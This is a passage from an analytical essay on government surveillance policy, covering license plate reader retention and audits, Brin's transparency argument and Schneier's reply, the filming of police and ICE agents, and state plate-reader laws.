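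The city ended the contract in February 2021. That June, the federal appeals court for the region ruled 8 to 7 that searching the images without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The planes have not returned. The city never paid for them out of its own budget, they worked only in daylight and good weather, and it would be hard to keep them secret again when they circle all day. The police kept their network of street cameras, which the ruling did not cover.

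### Whether anyone can recall copied data

Ending a program does not erase data that others have already copied. Baltimore's police had deleted most of their images by the time of the ruling but kept about 14%, covering some 265 hours of flying, because they related to criminal cases. San Diego is deleting its license plate records except those that officers saved as evidence. After bulk collection ended, the NSA had to preserve its old phone records for a time because of lawsuits that sought to end the program.

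The courts needed that evidence to decide the cases, and none of these agencies hid it. Copies outside the agency's control are harder to delete. When an officer in another state searches a city's records and saves the result, the city can ask for the copy to be deleted but usually cannot require it, and may not know the copy exists. Cave Creek gave this as its main reason for leaving.

The effect of deleting a surveillance database depends on how much of it has been copied. If each of San Diego's 500 cameras recorded 5,000 cars a day and records were deleted after 30 days, the database would hold 75 million records at any time. If police saved an assumed 1,000 records for each of the 600 investigations they reported, they would have copied 600,000, or less than 1%. Deleting the database would then remove more than 99% of the records and end the ability to look up a person nobody suspected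 at the time. The remaining copies would mostly concern people police had already singled out, so deletion would do little for anyone they had singled out wrongly.

The calculation changes if a thief like the Gravy Analytics hacker copies all 75 million records. Deleting records quickly limits the damage because a thief can steal only what hasn't been deleted. Location records also lose value as people move house and change cars, but a record of a visit to a clinic can harm someone years later.

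### Counting searches and records

Both sides cite contracts, probably because they are easy to count, but contracts are a poor measure of surveillance. A 2020 state audit found that the Los Angeles police had stored 320 million plate images, 99.9% of which showed cars that were not on any list of wanted vehicles when photographed. The department kept images for at least five years. If it had switched to 30 days, and the images had arrived at a steady rate, it would have deleted about 315 million of them without cancelling a contract. That year the department stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would occur, but it kept its plate readers.

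Flock's cut to its default retention period, from 30 days to seven, may have a larger effect than all the cancellations together. If every customer accepted the new default, the number of stored scans would fall by 77%, from about 20 billion, a month's worth, to 4.7 billion. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, by Senator Josh Hawley's figures. The 284 governments on the Institute for Justice's list, with an average of 24 cameras each, would account for less than 6% of them. However, customers can choose longer periods, and a shorter period does not reduce the alerts that officers receive when a wanted car drives past.

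Better measures are the number of records made, the number stored, and the number of searches per resident each year, including searches of neighbors' systems and purchased data. Flock can apply one officer's search to thousands of agencies' records at once, and each agency's log may then show it. Most of Pflugerville's 1.6 million outside searches therefore probably also appear in many other cities' logs. Adding up those logs would greatly exaggerate the total, so researchers should count each search once and note how many records it covered.

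Most of this information exists. Flock logs every search, and one resident got Pflugerville's figures by requesting them. The logs of data brokers and federal agencies are much harder to obtain. The Defense Intelligence Agency disclosed in 2021 that its staff had searched Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years, but only because a senator asked.

San Diego would be a good place to start. Researchers could compare the number of searches its police ran in 2025 with the total in 2029, including any requests to the sheriff, private camera owners and brokers. If the total had returned to its old level, the vote of November 2026 would have changed where police got their data but not how often they searched it.

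## Letting citizens watch the watchers

A city that gives up its plate readers can't stop the county sheriff or a data broker from tracking the same drivers. If some data collection will continue whatever voters decide, voters can still ask to see what the watchers see. Brin calls this reciprocal transparency, the idea that citizens should be able to watch the powerful as easily as the powerful watch them.

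### Two cities with the same cameras

Brin's chapter opens with two imaginary cities that have the same cameras but different rules about who may look. Only the police see the pictures in the first city, while anyone in the second can call up any camera on a wristwatch. There, a woman walking home late checks whether someone is waiting around the corner, and an officer arrests a shoplifter carefully because she knows that strangers are watching her. The city keeps cameras out of homes but puts them in police headquarters, so residents can watch the camera operators and make sure they look only for violent crime.

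He thinks criticism is the only cure for mistakes that anyone has found, but powerful people hate it and can often prevent it by controlling information. Scientists catch one another's errors because they can see one another's work, and he wants the public to check officials in the same way. Secrecy rules, in his view, instead rely on officials to enforce them against themselves.

He also thinks openness can protect privacy. In his restaurant analogy, diners could stare at one another but seldom do, partly because the person they stared at would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a nosy customer could poke a hole and stare unseen. Diners in the same room can see who is staring, but someone on a street can't see who is watching through a camera on a lamp post, so Brin's open city would also need a record of who looked at whom, which each resident could check.

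### Watching from below

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, was building wearable cameras long before phones had cameras. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) named the practice of recording those in authority after the French words for "below" and "to watch". They distinguished it from "coveillance", in which equals watch one another, and Brin wants people to do both.

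In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras and projectors through the streets and shops of a large Canadian city to see how people would react. Passers-by were mostly curious. Shop staff and guards often objected, especially in places with the most surveillance cameras, such as casinos and jewelry stores. The objections faded when the wearer pretended to be following orders, for instance by complaining into a headset to an imaginary boss.

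The five street performances had no counts or comparison group, so they illustrate a reaction but don't measure how common it is. They still suggest a difficulty for Brin's open city, which depends on people accepting recording by individuals, because people accepted recording more readily when an organization seemed to be behind it.

### Equal information and unequal power

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that the same information is worth more to someone who already has power. A police officer who sees a driver's identity card can search databases, open a file or put the driver on a watchlist. The driver gains nothing comparable by seeing the officer's card. Schneier suggested treating a person's power as an exponent applied to new information.

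In an example with invented numbers, the officer has an exponent of 2, the citizen has an exponent of 1, and we measure what each knows about the other in units.

| Situation | Officer knows | Citizen knows | Worth to officer | Worth to citizen | Officer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little surveillance of anyone | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 times |
| Brin's open city | 6 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 6 times |
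| Only the police can look | 6 | 3 | 36 | 3 | 12 times |
| Only officials are under watch | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 times |

Schneier is right that equal openness widens the gap from 3 times to 6, but, as Brin points out, the gap is wider still when only the police can look. They disagree mainly about whether the situations in the first and last rows are possible. Schneier wants cameras on police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but no mass surveillance of the public.

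*In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin's reply to Schneier, argues that the powerful would decide who counts as powerful. It challenges Schneier to name one time when elites let anyone take away their ability to watch. The National Security Agency's loss of its bulk phone records is at least a partial example, though it came after Brin wrote. Brin also argues that citizens can increase their own power by joining campaign groups, which have lawyers and members. They can, but a group usually gets involved after the encounter is over.

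Suppose a woman is filming an arrest, an officer wants her to stop, and each can look up the other's record. He sees her address, her past arrests and where her car has been, and she sees the complaints against him and every database search he has run. He can detain her or open a file on her within a minute. She can publish what she knows, but any penalty for him depends on a supervisor, a prosecutor or a jury.

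In October 2018, Keith Massimino stood on a public sidewalk in Waterbury, Connecticut, and filmed the outside of the police station. After about six and a half minutes, two officers told him he couldn't film there and demanded identification. He refused, and they arrested him and held him for several hours. The charge was dismissed about two and a half years later.

Massimino sued, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, decided *Massimino v. Benoit* (2026). The court held that the officers had violated his right to film but didn't owe him damages. They had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the right was clearly established at the time, and in that region it wasn't. The court also found that the officers had grounds to stop him briefly and that his refusal to identify himself justified the arrest. Brin had written that judges throw out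 such arrests "every time". Judges did end this one, but Massimino spent nearly eight years in litigation.

The earlier model of a watcher who weighs gains against penalties fits the officer too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrongful arrest is worth $200 to him in trouble avoided and that punishment would cost him $10,000. He holds back if

chance of proof × chance that someone acts on it × $10,000 > $200.

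If an official is the only witness people believe, the chance of proving his misconduct might be 10%, and institutions would have to act on more than 20% of proven cases to deter him. A recording might raise the chance of proof to 90%, and then acting on just over 2% of proven cases would be enough. The recording makes the same institutions nine times as effective, but it deters nobody if they never act.

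Schneier's own example fits this account. In 2005 Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old shooting suspect in New York, secretly recorded his interrogation on a music player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced a perjury charge. Crespo had almost no power himself, but he could use the recording because a court would hear it.

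### What cameras do to police

The Second Circuit joined eight other federal appeals courts in recognizing a right to record police in public. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on that right, according to a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF (2026)).

Researchers have instead mostly studied the cameras that officers wear. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies that compared officers with and without cameras, some of them randomized trials. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them on body cameras. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

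| Review | Change in use of force | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and colleagues | −6.8% (−19.5% to +7.9%) | −16.6% (−30.0% to −0.7%) |
| Jefferys and colleagues | −11% (−25% to +5%) | −18% (−39% to +12%) |

Only the drop in complaints in the first review is statistically significant, and Lum and colleagues can't tell whether officers behaved better or citizens reported less. The averages may hide differences in how much discretion officers had over recording. In one group of trials, officers who had to keep recording used force 37% less often than the comparison officers, while officers who chose when to record used it 71% more often. The researchers sorted the trials by how well officers had followed the rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, both reviews mention officers' discretion as a possible reason for the mixed results.

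Body cameras are a poor test of Brin's idea, because the police own the footage and the cameras point at citizens. The Council on Criminal Justice summarizes research in which domestic violence cases with footage produced more guilty pleas and verdicts. In lawsuits over excessive force, complete footage tended to help the defending officers. These outcomes may be fair in individual cases, but the arrangement is closer to Brin's police-only city than to his open one.

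Evidence on the effects of bystander videos comes mainly from individual cases, because researchers can't assign bystanders with phones at random. In 1991 George Holliday filmed Los Angeles officers beating Rodney King. A state jury acquitted the officers, and a federal jury later convicted two of them. In 2020 Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted that officer of murder.

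Cases like these show that a recording can discredit a false official account, but not that filming has made police less violent overall. According to figures quoted by FWD.us, a group that campaigns on criminal justice, American police killed 1,028 people in 2014 and 1,314 in 2025, as phones and body cameras spread. Many other things changed too, so the rise doesn't show that cameras failed, but it makes it hard to argue that they have deterred many killings.

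### Reporting on immigration agents

In 2013 Brin welcomed the right to film police as "settled law". He predicted on his transparency page that officers would keep breaking cameras for a while, until other bystanders filmed them doing it. The second Trump administration's immigration raids tested that prediction.

In 2025 several phone apps let people report where they had seen ICE agents. The best known, ICEBlock, alerted users within five miles and deleted each report after four hours. Apple removed it in October after the Justice Department demanded it, and Google dropped a similar app. Facebook took down a Chicago group with about 80,000 members. Officials said the apps endangered agents, citing a gunman who had looked for such apps before he fired at an ICE office in Dallas in September, killing two detainees. The location of an ICE office isn't secret, so the apps probably made little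 difference to the attack.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, also objected to people filming its agents. A spokeswoman called posting videos of agents "doxing" (the hostile publication of personal details), according to the Cato Institute. *DHS Says Recording or Following Law Enforcement 'Sure Sounds Like Obstruction'* (2025) reports that the department told the magazine Reason that recording or following officers "sure sounds like obstruction of justice". In January 2026 a federal judge found that plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a DHS policy on people who record its agents, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *ICE says it's illegal to record agents*.

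A lawsuit in Maine describes how agents used information about the people watching them. In Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), four observers allege that agents routinely photographed observers' faces and license plates. They say an agent phoned one of them, Carlyn Williams, to warn that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. He also entered her in an investigative database, and border officers later detained her and her spouse because of that entry. In June, an agent led another observer, Elinor Hilton, to the address on her driver's license and stopped in front of the house.

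The government told the court that a few officers had made empty threats against department policy, but its own witness later testified that agents who lead observers home are acting within their duties. This is one side's account, but it draws on government documents and depositions, which covered only two of the 24 ICE teams in the state. Williams and her spouse have stopped observing altogether, and the other two plaintiffs observe less or take precautions.

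Both sides in Maine recorded each other's cars and faces, but only the agents could turn a license plate into a home address. This is close to what Schneier expected, though the plaintiffs could also go to court, which is close to what Brin was counting on.

Efforts to make agents easier to identify have also had setbacks. After agents killed two US citizens in January 2026, the department promised to supply body cameras "rapidly". *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty* (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026) reported in July that the lack of cameras was still clouding investigations of fatal shootings. California tried to require federal agents to wear visible identification, but an appeals court ruled in October that it could not (Bilyk, 2026, *CA can't prosecute ICE agents who don't wear visible badges*).

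### Maps of the cameras

On Christmas Eve 2002, volunteers photographed security cameras in shopping malls for World Sousveillance Day, which was Mann's idea (Ottawa Citizen (2002)). Volunteers now map license plate readers in much the same way. DeFlock, a website a software engineer started in 2024, shows the locations of tens of thousands of readers, most of them Flock's. In early 2025, Flock demanded that the site change its name, claiming harm to Flock's trademark, but the site kept the name and stayed up.

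A map shows drivers where the readers are but not who searches the records. The police keep logs of those searches, and in many American states residents can request them under public records laws, as the resident of Pflugerville did. The logs are the nearest thing to Brin's camera in the control room, since they show what the watchers were looking for.

Brin expected that people who could see how a surveillance system was used would learn to live with it. Instead, residents who saw the logs often asked their councils to cancel the contracts, and many councils did. His method of accountability perhaps worked better there than he had hoped, and it reduced surveillance, which he had thought impossible.

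### People who need to stay hidden

Opening the cameras to everyone also gives stalkers access. Brin raised the problem himself when he asked whether his open city should bar convicted felons from the network, since someone might use it to follow a person home. That rule would do little, because most stalkers have no felony conviction.

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million Americans aged 16 or over, about 1.3%, were stalked in 2019. At that rate, a city with a million residents of that age would have 13,000 victims a year. If one in 100 had a stalker who used the cameras to find them, that would be 130 people. Police officers also misuse plate readers to track former partners, but a city of that size might have 2,000 officers, and opening the network to the public would multiply the number of possible searchers by 500.

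The restaurant's safeguard, that people who stare get caught, is weak here. A woman could learn from a log that her former husband had searched for her face, but she already knows he is looking for her, and by the time she reads the alert he knows where she is. Exposure deters people who would be embarrassed by it, but it does much less to deter someone planning violence.

American law already deals with this problem by restricting access to drivers' records. In 1989 a man obsessed with the actress Rebecca Schaeffer hired a detective, who got her address from California's motor vehicle department. The man went to her door and shot her. Congress later passed the restriction, with an exception for government agencies. It protects people in hiding, but it also means that an agent in Maine can look up an observer's plate while the observer can't look up the agent's. Equal access would require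 either letting the public, including stalkers, see the records or barring the police from them.

A narrower version would avoid most of this harm by letting the public see officers on duty, police search logs and the insides of police buildings, but not search for private individuals. Schneier wanted roughly this. Brin's objection that elites would draw the line has proved only partly right, since the judges in *Massimino* drew it against the police.

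Courts have given people less protection to film police indoors. New York's highest court ruled in June 2026 that the state and city laws protecting people who film police don't apply in police station lobbies, even those open to the public, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The NYS and NYC "Right to Record Acts"* (2026). In Brin's open city, by contrast, there were cameras well beyond the lobby.

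### What the strategy needs

The strategy needs access, and some kinds are much easier to get than others. Bystanders already own cameras and can film if officials leave them alone, but they can see control rooms and search logs only if officials let them. Techdirt's *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008) argues that officials who want cameras on the street don't want them in police headquarters. Boing Boing (2008) adds that the public can't be sure the powerful have disclosed everything. Brin relies on whistleblowers to reveal what is withheld. Edward Snowden is a good example, but he revealed the phone records program about seven years after its court orders began.

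App stores are another weak point. The First Amendment limits what the government may do to someone who reports a raid, but it doesn't oblige Apple to distribute an app for reporting raids. People can still use websites, which are harder to remove, though fewer people will receive an alert in time.

Legal protection has to cover more than arrest, because a right to film is worth much less if an agency may lawfully keep a file on everyone who exercises it. The agents responded to Williams's filming with a database entry rather than a criminal charge. She is asking the court to remove the label from her record and to bar agents from using information they collected because she was observing them.

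Finally, someone with authority has to act on what citizens see. In *Snooping vs. privacy*, Brin proposed replacing the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance with one that hears both sides, and making inspectors general answer to someone outside the agencies they inspect. These proposals are sensible, but they rely on laws that bind the powerful, and he expects elites to evade such laws when the purpose is privacy. If courts and legislatures are strong enough to make the police open a control room to citizens, they may also be strong enough to limit what it collects.

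## Limiting how data is used instead of whether it is collected

Brin would respond to cameras that nobody can remove by letting everyone look through them. Another approach is to leave the cameras running but restrict who may search the records, for what reasons, and what anyone may do with the results. *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by President Barack Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), argues for this approach.

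### Why the council gave up on limiting collection

Sensors usually record more than their owners need. A camera that watches a shop door for burglars also films the people walking past. Often nobody can tell at the time whether a recording is sensitive, because that depends on what someone later combines it with, or on software that doesn't exist yet. A rule against collecting sensitive data would therefore miss much of it or forbid nearly all collection. PCAST had no faith in consent either, because people read the notices they agree to only in a "fantasy world". It also distrusted deletion, because copies spread, and advised policymakers to assume that "data, once created, are permanent".

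A law can describe the moment when harm happens, such as when an insurer refuses a customer. The council wanted governments to regulate at that point. It expected limits on collection and storage to work only through "severe and economically damaging measures".

Some members had an interest in this conclusion. Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, sat on the working group, and Mundie had just published the same argument in *Foreign Affairs*. The advice also conflicted with the White House's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which included limits on collection. The Technology Policy Institute's *White House Privacy Reports Challenge Privacy Bill of Rights* (2014) noted this conflict and approved of it.

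The reasoning applies better to phones and shopping records than to license plate readers. A record of a car's plate, location and time is clearly personal even without a future algorithm to analyze it. A city can stop making such records by canceling a contract, which does little economic damage. The council itself accepted that a government can set retention rules for its own data.

### Purposes, permission and logs

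The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026), a draft law for states to copy, combines rules on use with retention periods, reporting and penalties. A similar set of rules took effect in Connecticut on 1 October 2026, and Chen (2026) summarizes it for the state's legislators in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*.

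Under Connecticut law, police may compare license plates with lists of stolen cars and wanted people, and may search for a car in a criminal investigation if they reasonably suspect that someone committed a crime. They may not use plate-reader data to enforce immigration law or to investigate abortions that are legal in the state. But other public agencies may use plate readers to collect parking fines and car taxes, so a purpose limit can also authorize new purposes.

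Access rules determine who may search the data and who must approve the search first. An officer in Connecticut must record the reason for a search and any case number. Police from the three neighboring states must promise in writing to follow the rules. Nearly all other outside agencies need a warrant, as police usually do for phone location records under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

Approval does little if someone with access searches on behalf of someone without it. California bans sharing license plate data with federal agencies. But The Ark, a newspaper north of San Francisco, reported that a Beverly Hills police officer searched 18,000 cameras belonging to 613 agencies in September 2025 because a federal drug agent had asked for the search by phone.

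Auditors are supposed to find such cases by reading search logs, but they depend on the reasons officers record. *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (The Markup, 2025) reports that CalMatters counted more than 64,000 vague reasons among 491,000 searches in about a month. An auditor could not judge whether those searches, about 13% of the total, were proper without asking for more information.

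### What a retention period reveals about one commuter

Suppose a woman drives to work and back on weekdays and passes four plate readers each way, about seven minutes apart. Every Thursday evening she drives to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting, and every three months to a cancer clinic, passing one reader each way. The table shows what someone who opened the database on a random day would find about her.

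| Retention period | Records of her car | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | none or one | where she is, if she has just passed a reader |
| 7 days | about 42 | her commute and one Thursday trip |
| 30 days | about 176 | her commute, four Thursday trips and, one time in three, a clinic visit |
| 1 year | about 2,100 | all of that, every clinic visit and her holidays |
| No limit, after ten years | about 21,000 | also her former jobs and homes, and habits she has given up |

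Cutting retention from a year to 30 days deletes 92% of the records but hides very little of a driver's weekly routine. It does much more to hide rare events and the distant past. A 30-day database also covers more time than the 28 days of GPS tracking that troubled five justices in *Jones*, although a few license plate readers record a car's movements much less completely than a GPS device does.

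New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated* allows police to check passing plates against lists of wanted cars, but requires them to destroy each record within three minutes unless it led to an arrest or a citation, or matched a bulletin for a missing or wanted person. The database therefore keeps no history of other cars, and it contains a record of the woman for only 24 minutes of each working day. The attorney general may inspect any plate reader or server. If an agency repeatedly breaks the rules, the attorney general may ask a court to ban it from using readers and to confiscate its devices.

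The rule hinders police when they learn of a crime late. If a burglar drives off at 2 a.m., the record of the car is gone by the time the homeowner wakes at 7. New Hampshire's legislature could have dropped the rule by letting the law expire in January 2027 as scheduled, but it cancelled the expiry in May 2026, as New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1059 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows. Other states now treat the law as a model, according to NHPR's *As states seek to rein in Flock license plate cameras* (2026).

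New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping data is close to a ban on collection. PCAST listed retention among the things it thought governments could not usefully regulate. The New Hampshire law is evidence against that view for police equipment, although the law's lasting for years doesn't show that everyone obeys it.

Most states are far more permissive. At least 28 have a statute on plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*, but several of these don't limit how long the data can be kept. The Kansas statute, for example, only exempts the data from public records requests.

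| State | How long police may keep plate records |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes |
| Connecticut, Virginia, Maine | 21 days |
| California | 60 days for the Highway Patrol; other agencies choose and publish a period |
| Arkansas | 150 days |
| Georgia | 30 months |
| Colorado | 3 years, under a law on government camera footage generally |
| Texas, New York, Ohio and 19 others | no plate reader statute |

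More states are passing laws on license plate readers. In 2025 lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted them, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). California's governor vetoed a bill that year. Six more states passed laws in 2026. Virginia's governor wanted a retention limit of 30 days instead of 21, but the state House rejected his changes by 47 votes to 46, according to Land Line (2025). Rhode Island issued statewide standards in October 2026, but they are voluntary for now, according to Wright's *Rhode Island has new rules for Flock cameras* (2026).

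### Penalties and prosecutions

Connecticut's attorney general can sue a vendor that shares data without permission, and a court can impose up to $2,500 per violation. If a vendor there allowed 600,000 unapproved searches of a city's records, and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion. Police departments risk much less. A driver who sues a department can win a court order and perhaps legal fees, but not damages under the act. An officer who knowingly misuses the data with malicious intent can lose the certification that police need to work.

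Some officers have faced criminal charges, usually for tracking people they knew. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, pleaded guilty after using a nearby city's license plate readers in 2022 to follow his estranged wife. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, also in Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times. He lost his certification, but prosecutors did not charge him. In November 2025, state agents in Georgia arrested the police chief of Braselton on charges including stalking and misuse of plate readers. Early in 2026, Milwaukee prosecutors charged an officer they accused of searching almost 180 times for a woman he was dating and her former partner. The Washington Post's count of more than 50 officers includes some who have not been convicted.

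A department could catch most cases like these cheaply. Its log records the officer and the plate for each search, so a simple program could list every plate that one officer has searched more than ten times without a case number. The Sedgwick chief would have appeared on that list early, although in a small department the chief may be the one who reviews it. In Milwaukee, one of the people the officer had looked up discovered the searches on a website that compiles published logs.

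### Banning the harmful decision

The last tool is to forbid decisions based on the data. PCAST's example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American employers and health insurers from discriminating based on people's genes. Such a ban protects people even after their information has leaked, which no other tool in this section does. For example, an employer who buys a stolen list of clinic visitors still may not use it to reject an applicant.

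Bans on using data in certain ways are hard to enforce because violations are hard to prove. Suppose a company rejects 30% of all job applicants but 50% of those it knows have visited a cancer clinic. If 40 clinic visitors apply, it rejects about 20 instead of 12, a gap that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If ten apply, it rejects five instead of three, which could easily be luck. A regulator can therefore catch a large employer, but not a landlord with six flats. The regulator also needs to know who visited the clinic, so enforcing the ban means giving another agency the sensitive list.

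Congress seems to have seen the problem, because the genetic law also forbids employers to ask for genetic information. The council's own example of a limit on use therefore depends partly on a limit on collection. The first case under the law to reach a jury was decided on the ban on asking. A warehouse company in Atlanta had taken cheek swabs from two workers to find out who was leaving feces on the floor. Neither worker's DNA matched, and neither lost his job, but in 2015 a jury awarded them more than $2 million because the company had asked.

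### The case against storing the data first

Opponents argue that stored data attracts new uses. San Diego installed its streetlight cameras to count cars, and the police were using them within a few years. A use rule is also easier to undo than a limit on collection. If a legislature repeals a limit on use, police can search everything already collected that same day, whereas after the repeal of a ban on collection they begin with an empty database. For the commuter above, they could search about 176 records under 30-day retention and 21,000 if the city has kept ten years of them. The council's premise that data are permanent strengthens this objection because it implies that every future government will inherit the records.

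Stored data can also be stolen, as Gravy Analytics found out, and a thief doesn't read the list of permitted purposes.

The council could reply that limits on collection have gaps too. Vermont set strict rules on plate data more than a decade ago, and its police told legislators that they no longer used such surveillance. But they had run more than 100 searches since 2023 on cameras in other states, which the law didn't mention (Rose, 2026, *Vermont lawmakers tried to curb license plate surveillance*). That is few compared with Mountain View, a Californian city with detailed rules on use, which received about 100 searches from unapproved agencies every couple of hours.

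### Mountain View

Mountain View's council approved license plate readers in 2024 on the understanding that the police would control who searched the records. Other California agencies had to get permission and accept the city's policy before searching, and about 75 did. The first camera went up that August. In January 2026 the police discovered that a "statewide lookup" setting had been on from the start, which let any California agency that had opted in search the records. For about three months in 2024, a similar national setting had let federal agencies, including two Air Force bases, search the first camera's records.

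More than 250 unapproved agencies searched Mountain View's license plate data roughly 600,000 times between December 2024 and December 2025, according to the count of police logs in Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). Others have repeated that figure. City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) confirms that 29 of the 30 cameras were open to unapproved agencies but gives no number of searches. As in Pflugerville, one officer's search can reach many cities at once, so most of the 600,000 were probably not about anyone in Mountain View. Nobody outside the police can check, because the department blacked out the reasons for the searches.

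The city blames Flock for turning the settings on. A Flock spokeswoman told the Palo Alto Daily Post that an agency always controls its own settings (*Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras*, 2026). No logs exist to show who turned them on.

Mountain View police had been running audits the whole time, but these mostly checked the department's own officers, and random checks of outside access found nothing wrong, according to Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026). With about 1,500 unapproved searches a day, a random sample should have turned one up almost at once, so the checks were probably looking at the wrong records. A deeper audit eventually found the unapproved searches. The city calls that audit "department-initiated", while the police chief said the newspaper's request for the logs, filed the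 previous July, had partly prompted it.

The chief shut off the cameras on 2 February 2026, though he still thought them useful and credited them with helping to identify or arrest 41 suspects. The city had paid $154,650, or about $3,800 per suspect. On 24 February the council voted unanimously to end the contract. One member raised the idea of substituting other cities' cameras for the city's own by letting police search them, but colleagues rejected it, San José Spotlight (2026) reports.

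### San Jose

Neighboring San Jose kept its license plate readers. On 10 March 2026 its council voted unanimously to store their data for 30 days instead of one year and to keep cameras away from houses of worship and some clinics (Phan, 2026, *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*). The police chief proposed the changes. The city has 474 cameras, about 16 times as many as Mountain View had, so its vote left far more drivers under surveillance than Mountain View's vote freed from it.

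Keeping cameras away from a clinic hides visits less well than it seems to, because a car recorded by readers on both sides of the neighborhood has evidently stopped somewhere in between. The shorter retention period is more valuable. It would have limited what outsiders could find in Mountain View to the previous month, though it would not have stopped them from searching. San Jose has also proposed requiring a case number for each search, which an auditor could check against the officer's stated reason.

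### Whether audits or outsiders find the abuse

| Place | What went wrong | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, California | 250 unapproved agencies searched for over a year | police audit, partly prompted by a newspaper |
| Tiburon, California | 41 agencies ran searches that may have broken state law | newspaper; a police audit that its inquiry prompted found 19 of them |
| Palo Alto, California | outside agencies had access that city leaders did not know about | newspaper |
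| Pflugerville, Texas | 1.6 million outside searches | resident |
| Vermont | police searched cameras in other states | reporters |
| Chandler, Arizona | one unexplained use in three years | police audit |

Outsiders found most of these cases, and the list probably understates how often abuse goes unnoticed, since reporters have examined few cities. The Almanac (2026) notes that several Palo Alto leaders had said publicly that, as far as they knew, out-of-state agencies could not access the city's data. Audits do catch some misuse, as in Chandler. Berkeley PAB also lists a case that Berkeley's own police detected in July 2025. Audits seem to work best on a department's own officers, because the department can look up their cases.

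Searches by outside agencies are harder to control. In Tiburon, a small town north of San Francisco, other agencies searched the town's cameras 1.22 million times in the second half of 2025. By The Ark's count, 16,029 of those searches, or 1.3%, mentioned federal agencies or task forces in ways that may have broken state law. The police chief disputes that such a mention proves illegal sharing. The town's own keywords would have found about 500 of the 16,029. The town has since promised to audit at least five outside searches a month.

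If those five are random, the chance that at least one is a suspect search is

1 − (1 − 0.013)⁵ ≈ 6%.

To have a 95% chance of catching a suspect search, the town would need to check about 230 searches a month. At ten minutes each, that takes 38 hours and costs about $1,900 a month, or $23,000 a year. Tiburon's roughly ten cameras cost about $30,000 a year at Flock's usual fee, so the audit would add about three-quarters to the price. It would mostly catch searches by two county sheriffs, who ran 97% of the suspect ones. To have the same chance of catching one by the other 39 agencies, the town would need to check about 6,600 a month.

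The calculation assumes that a reviewer can recognize a bad search, which became harder in December 2025. Flock gave California officers a menu of crime categories to choose from and made the written explanation optional. It also blocked words related to immigration and abortion as reasons, but an officer who gets an error can choose another category and run the same search. Around the same time, Flock removed officers' names and the searched plates from the logs that cities use to check outside agencies. It cited officers' safety and the integrity of investigations. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union and investigators at the Electronic Frontier Foundation say the change breaks a state law that requires both details. Without the plates, the victim in Milwaukee could not have found himself in such a log. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had already warned that a city's logs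 can't show who reaches its data through the vendor's wider platform.

Restricting access worked better than reading logs. In October 2025, eight agencies ran 1,013 suspect searches on the cameras of Mill Valley, near Tiburon. In November the city cut the number of agencies with access to six, and the newspaper found no suspect searches that month. The new menu could not yet have hidden any. Meanwhile, Tiburon increased the number of agencies with access to its cameras from 132 to 199.

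Rules on use therefore take a lot of work to enforce for plate readers, and they depend on logs that the vendor can change. A limit on collection is easier to check, since one person could visit all 30 of Mountain View's poles in an afternoon. A retention limit falls in between, because an inspector needs access to the server but doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. In New Hampshire, keeping an ordinary record for four minutes is illegal, whatever the officer meant to do with it.

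The council's advice makes more sense for phones. Nobody can tell by looking at a street whether a data broker is collecting phone locations, so checking a limit on collection also requires an inspector with access to the company's servers, and may cost as much as checking a limit on use.

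## Making tracking costly again by technical design

Rules on how data is used and how long it is kept need inspectors to enforce them. Engineers can avoid that need by designing products so that readable records never reach a server. An officer, a thief or a foreign agency then has to pay to track each person separately, whatever the law allows.

Kamp doubts that technical design can make tracking costly again. He argues that surveillance is a problem of cost, so "only solutions that affect the economics of the situation can possibly work", and he doesn't think cryptography is one of them. He is right to judge solutions by their economic effect, but some designs do change the economics of tracking.

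### What end-to-end encryption makes expensive

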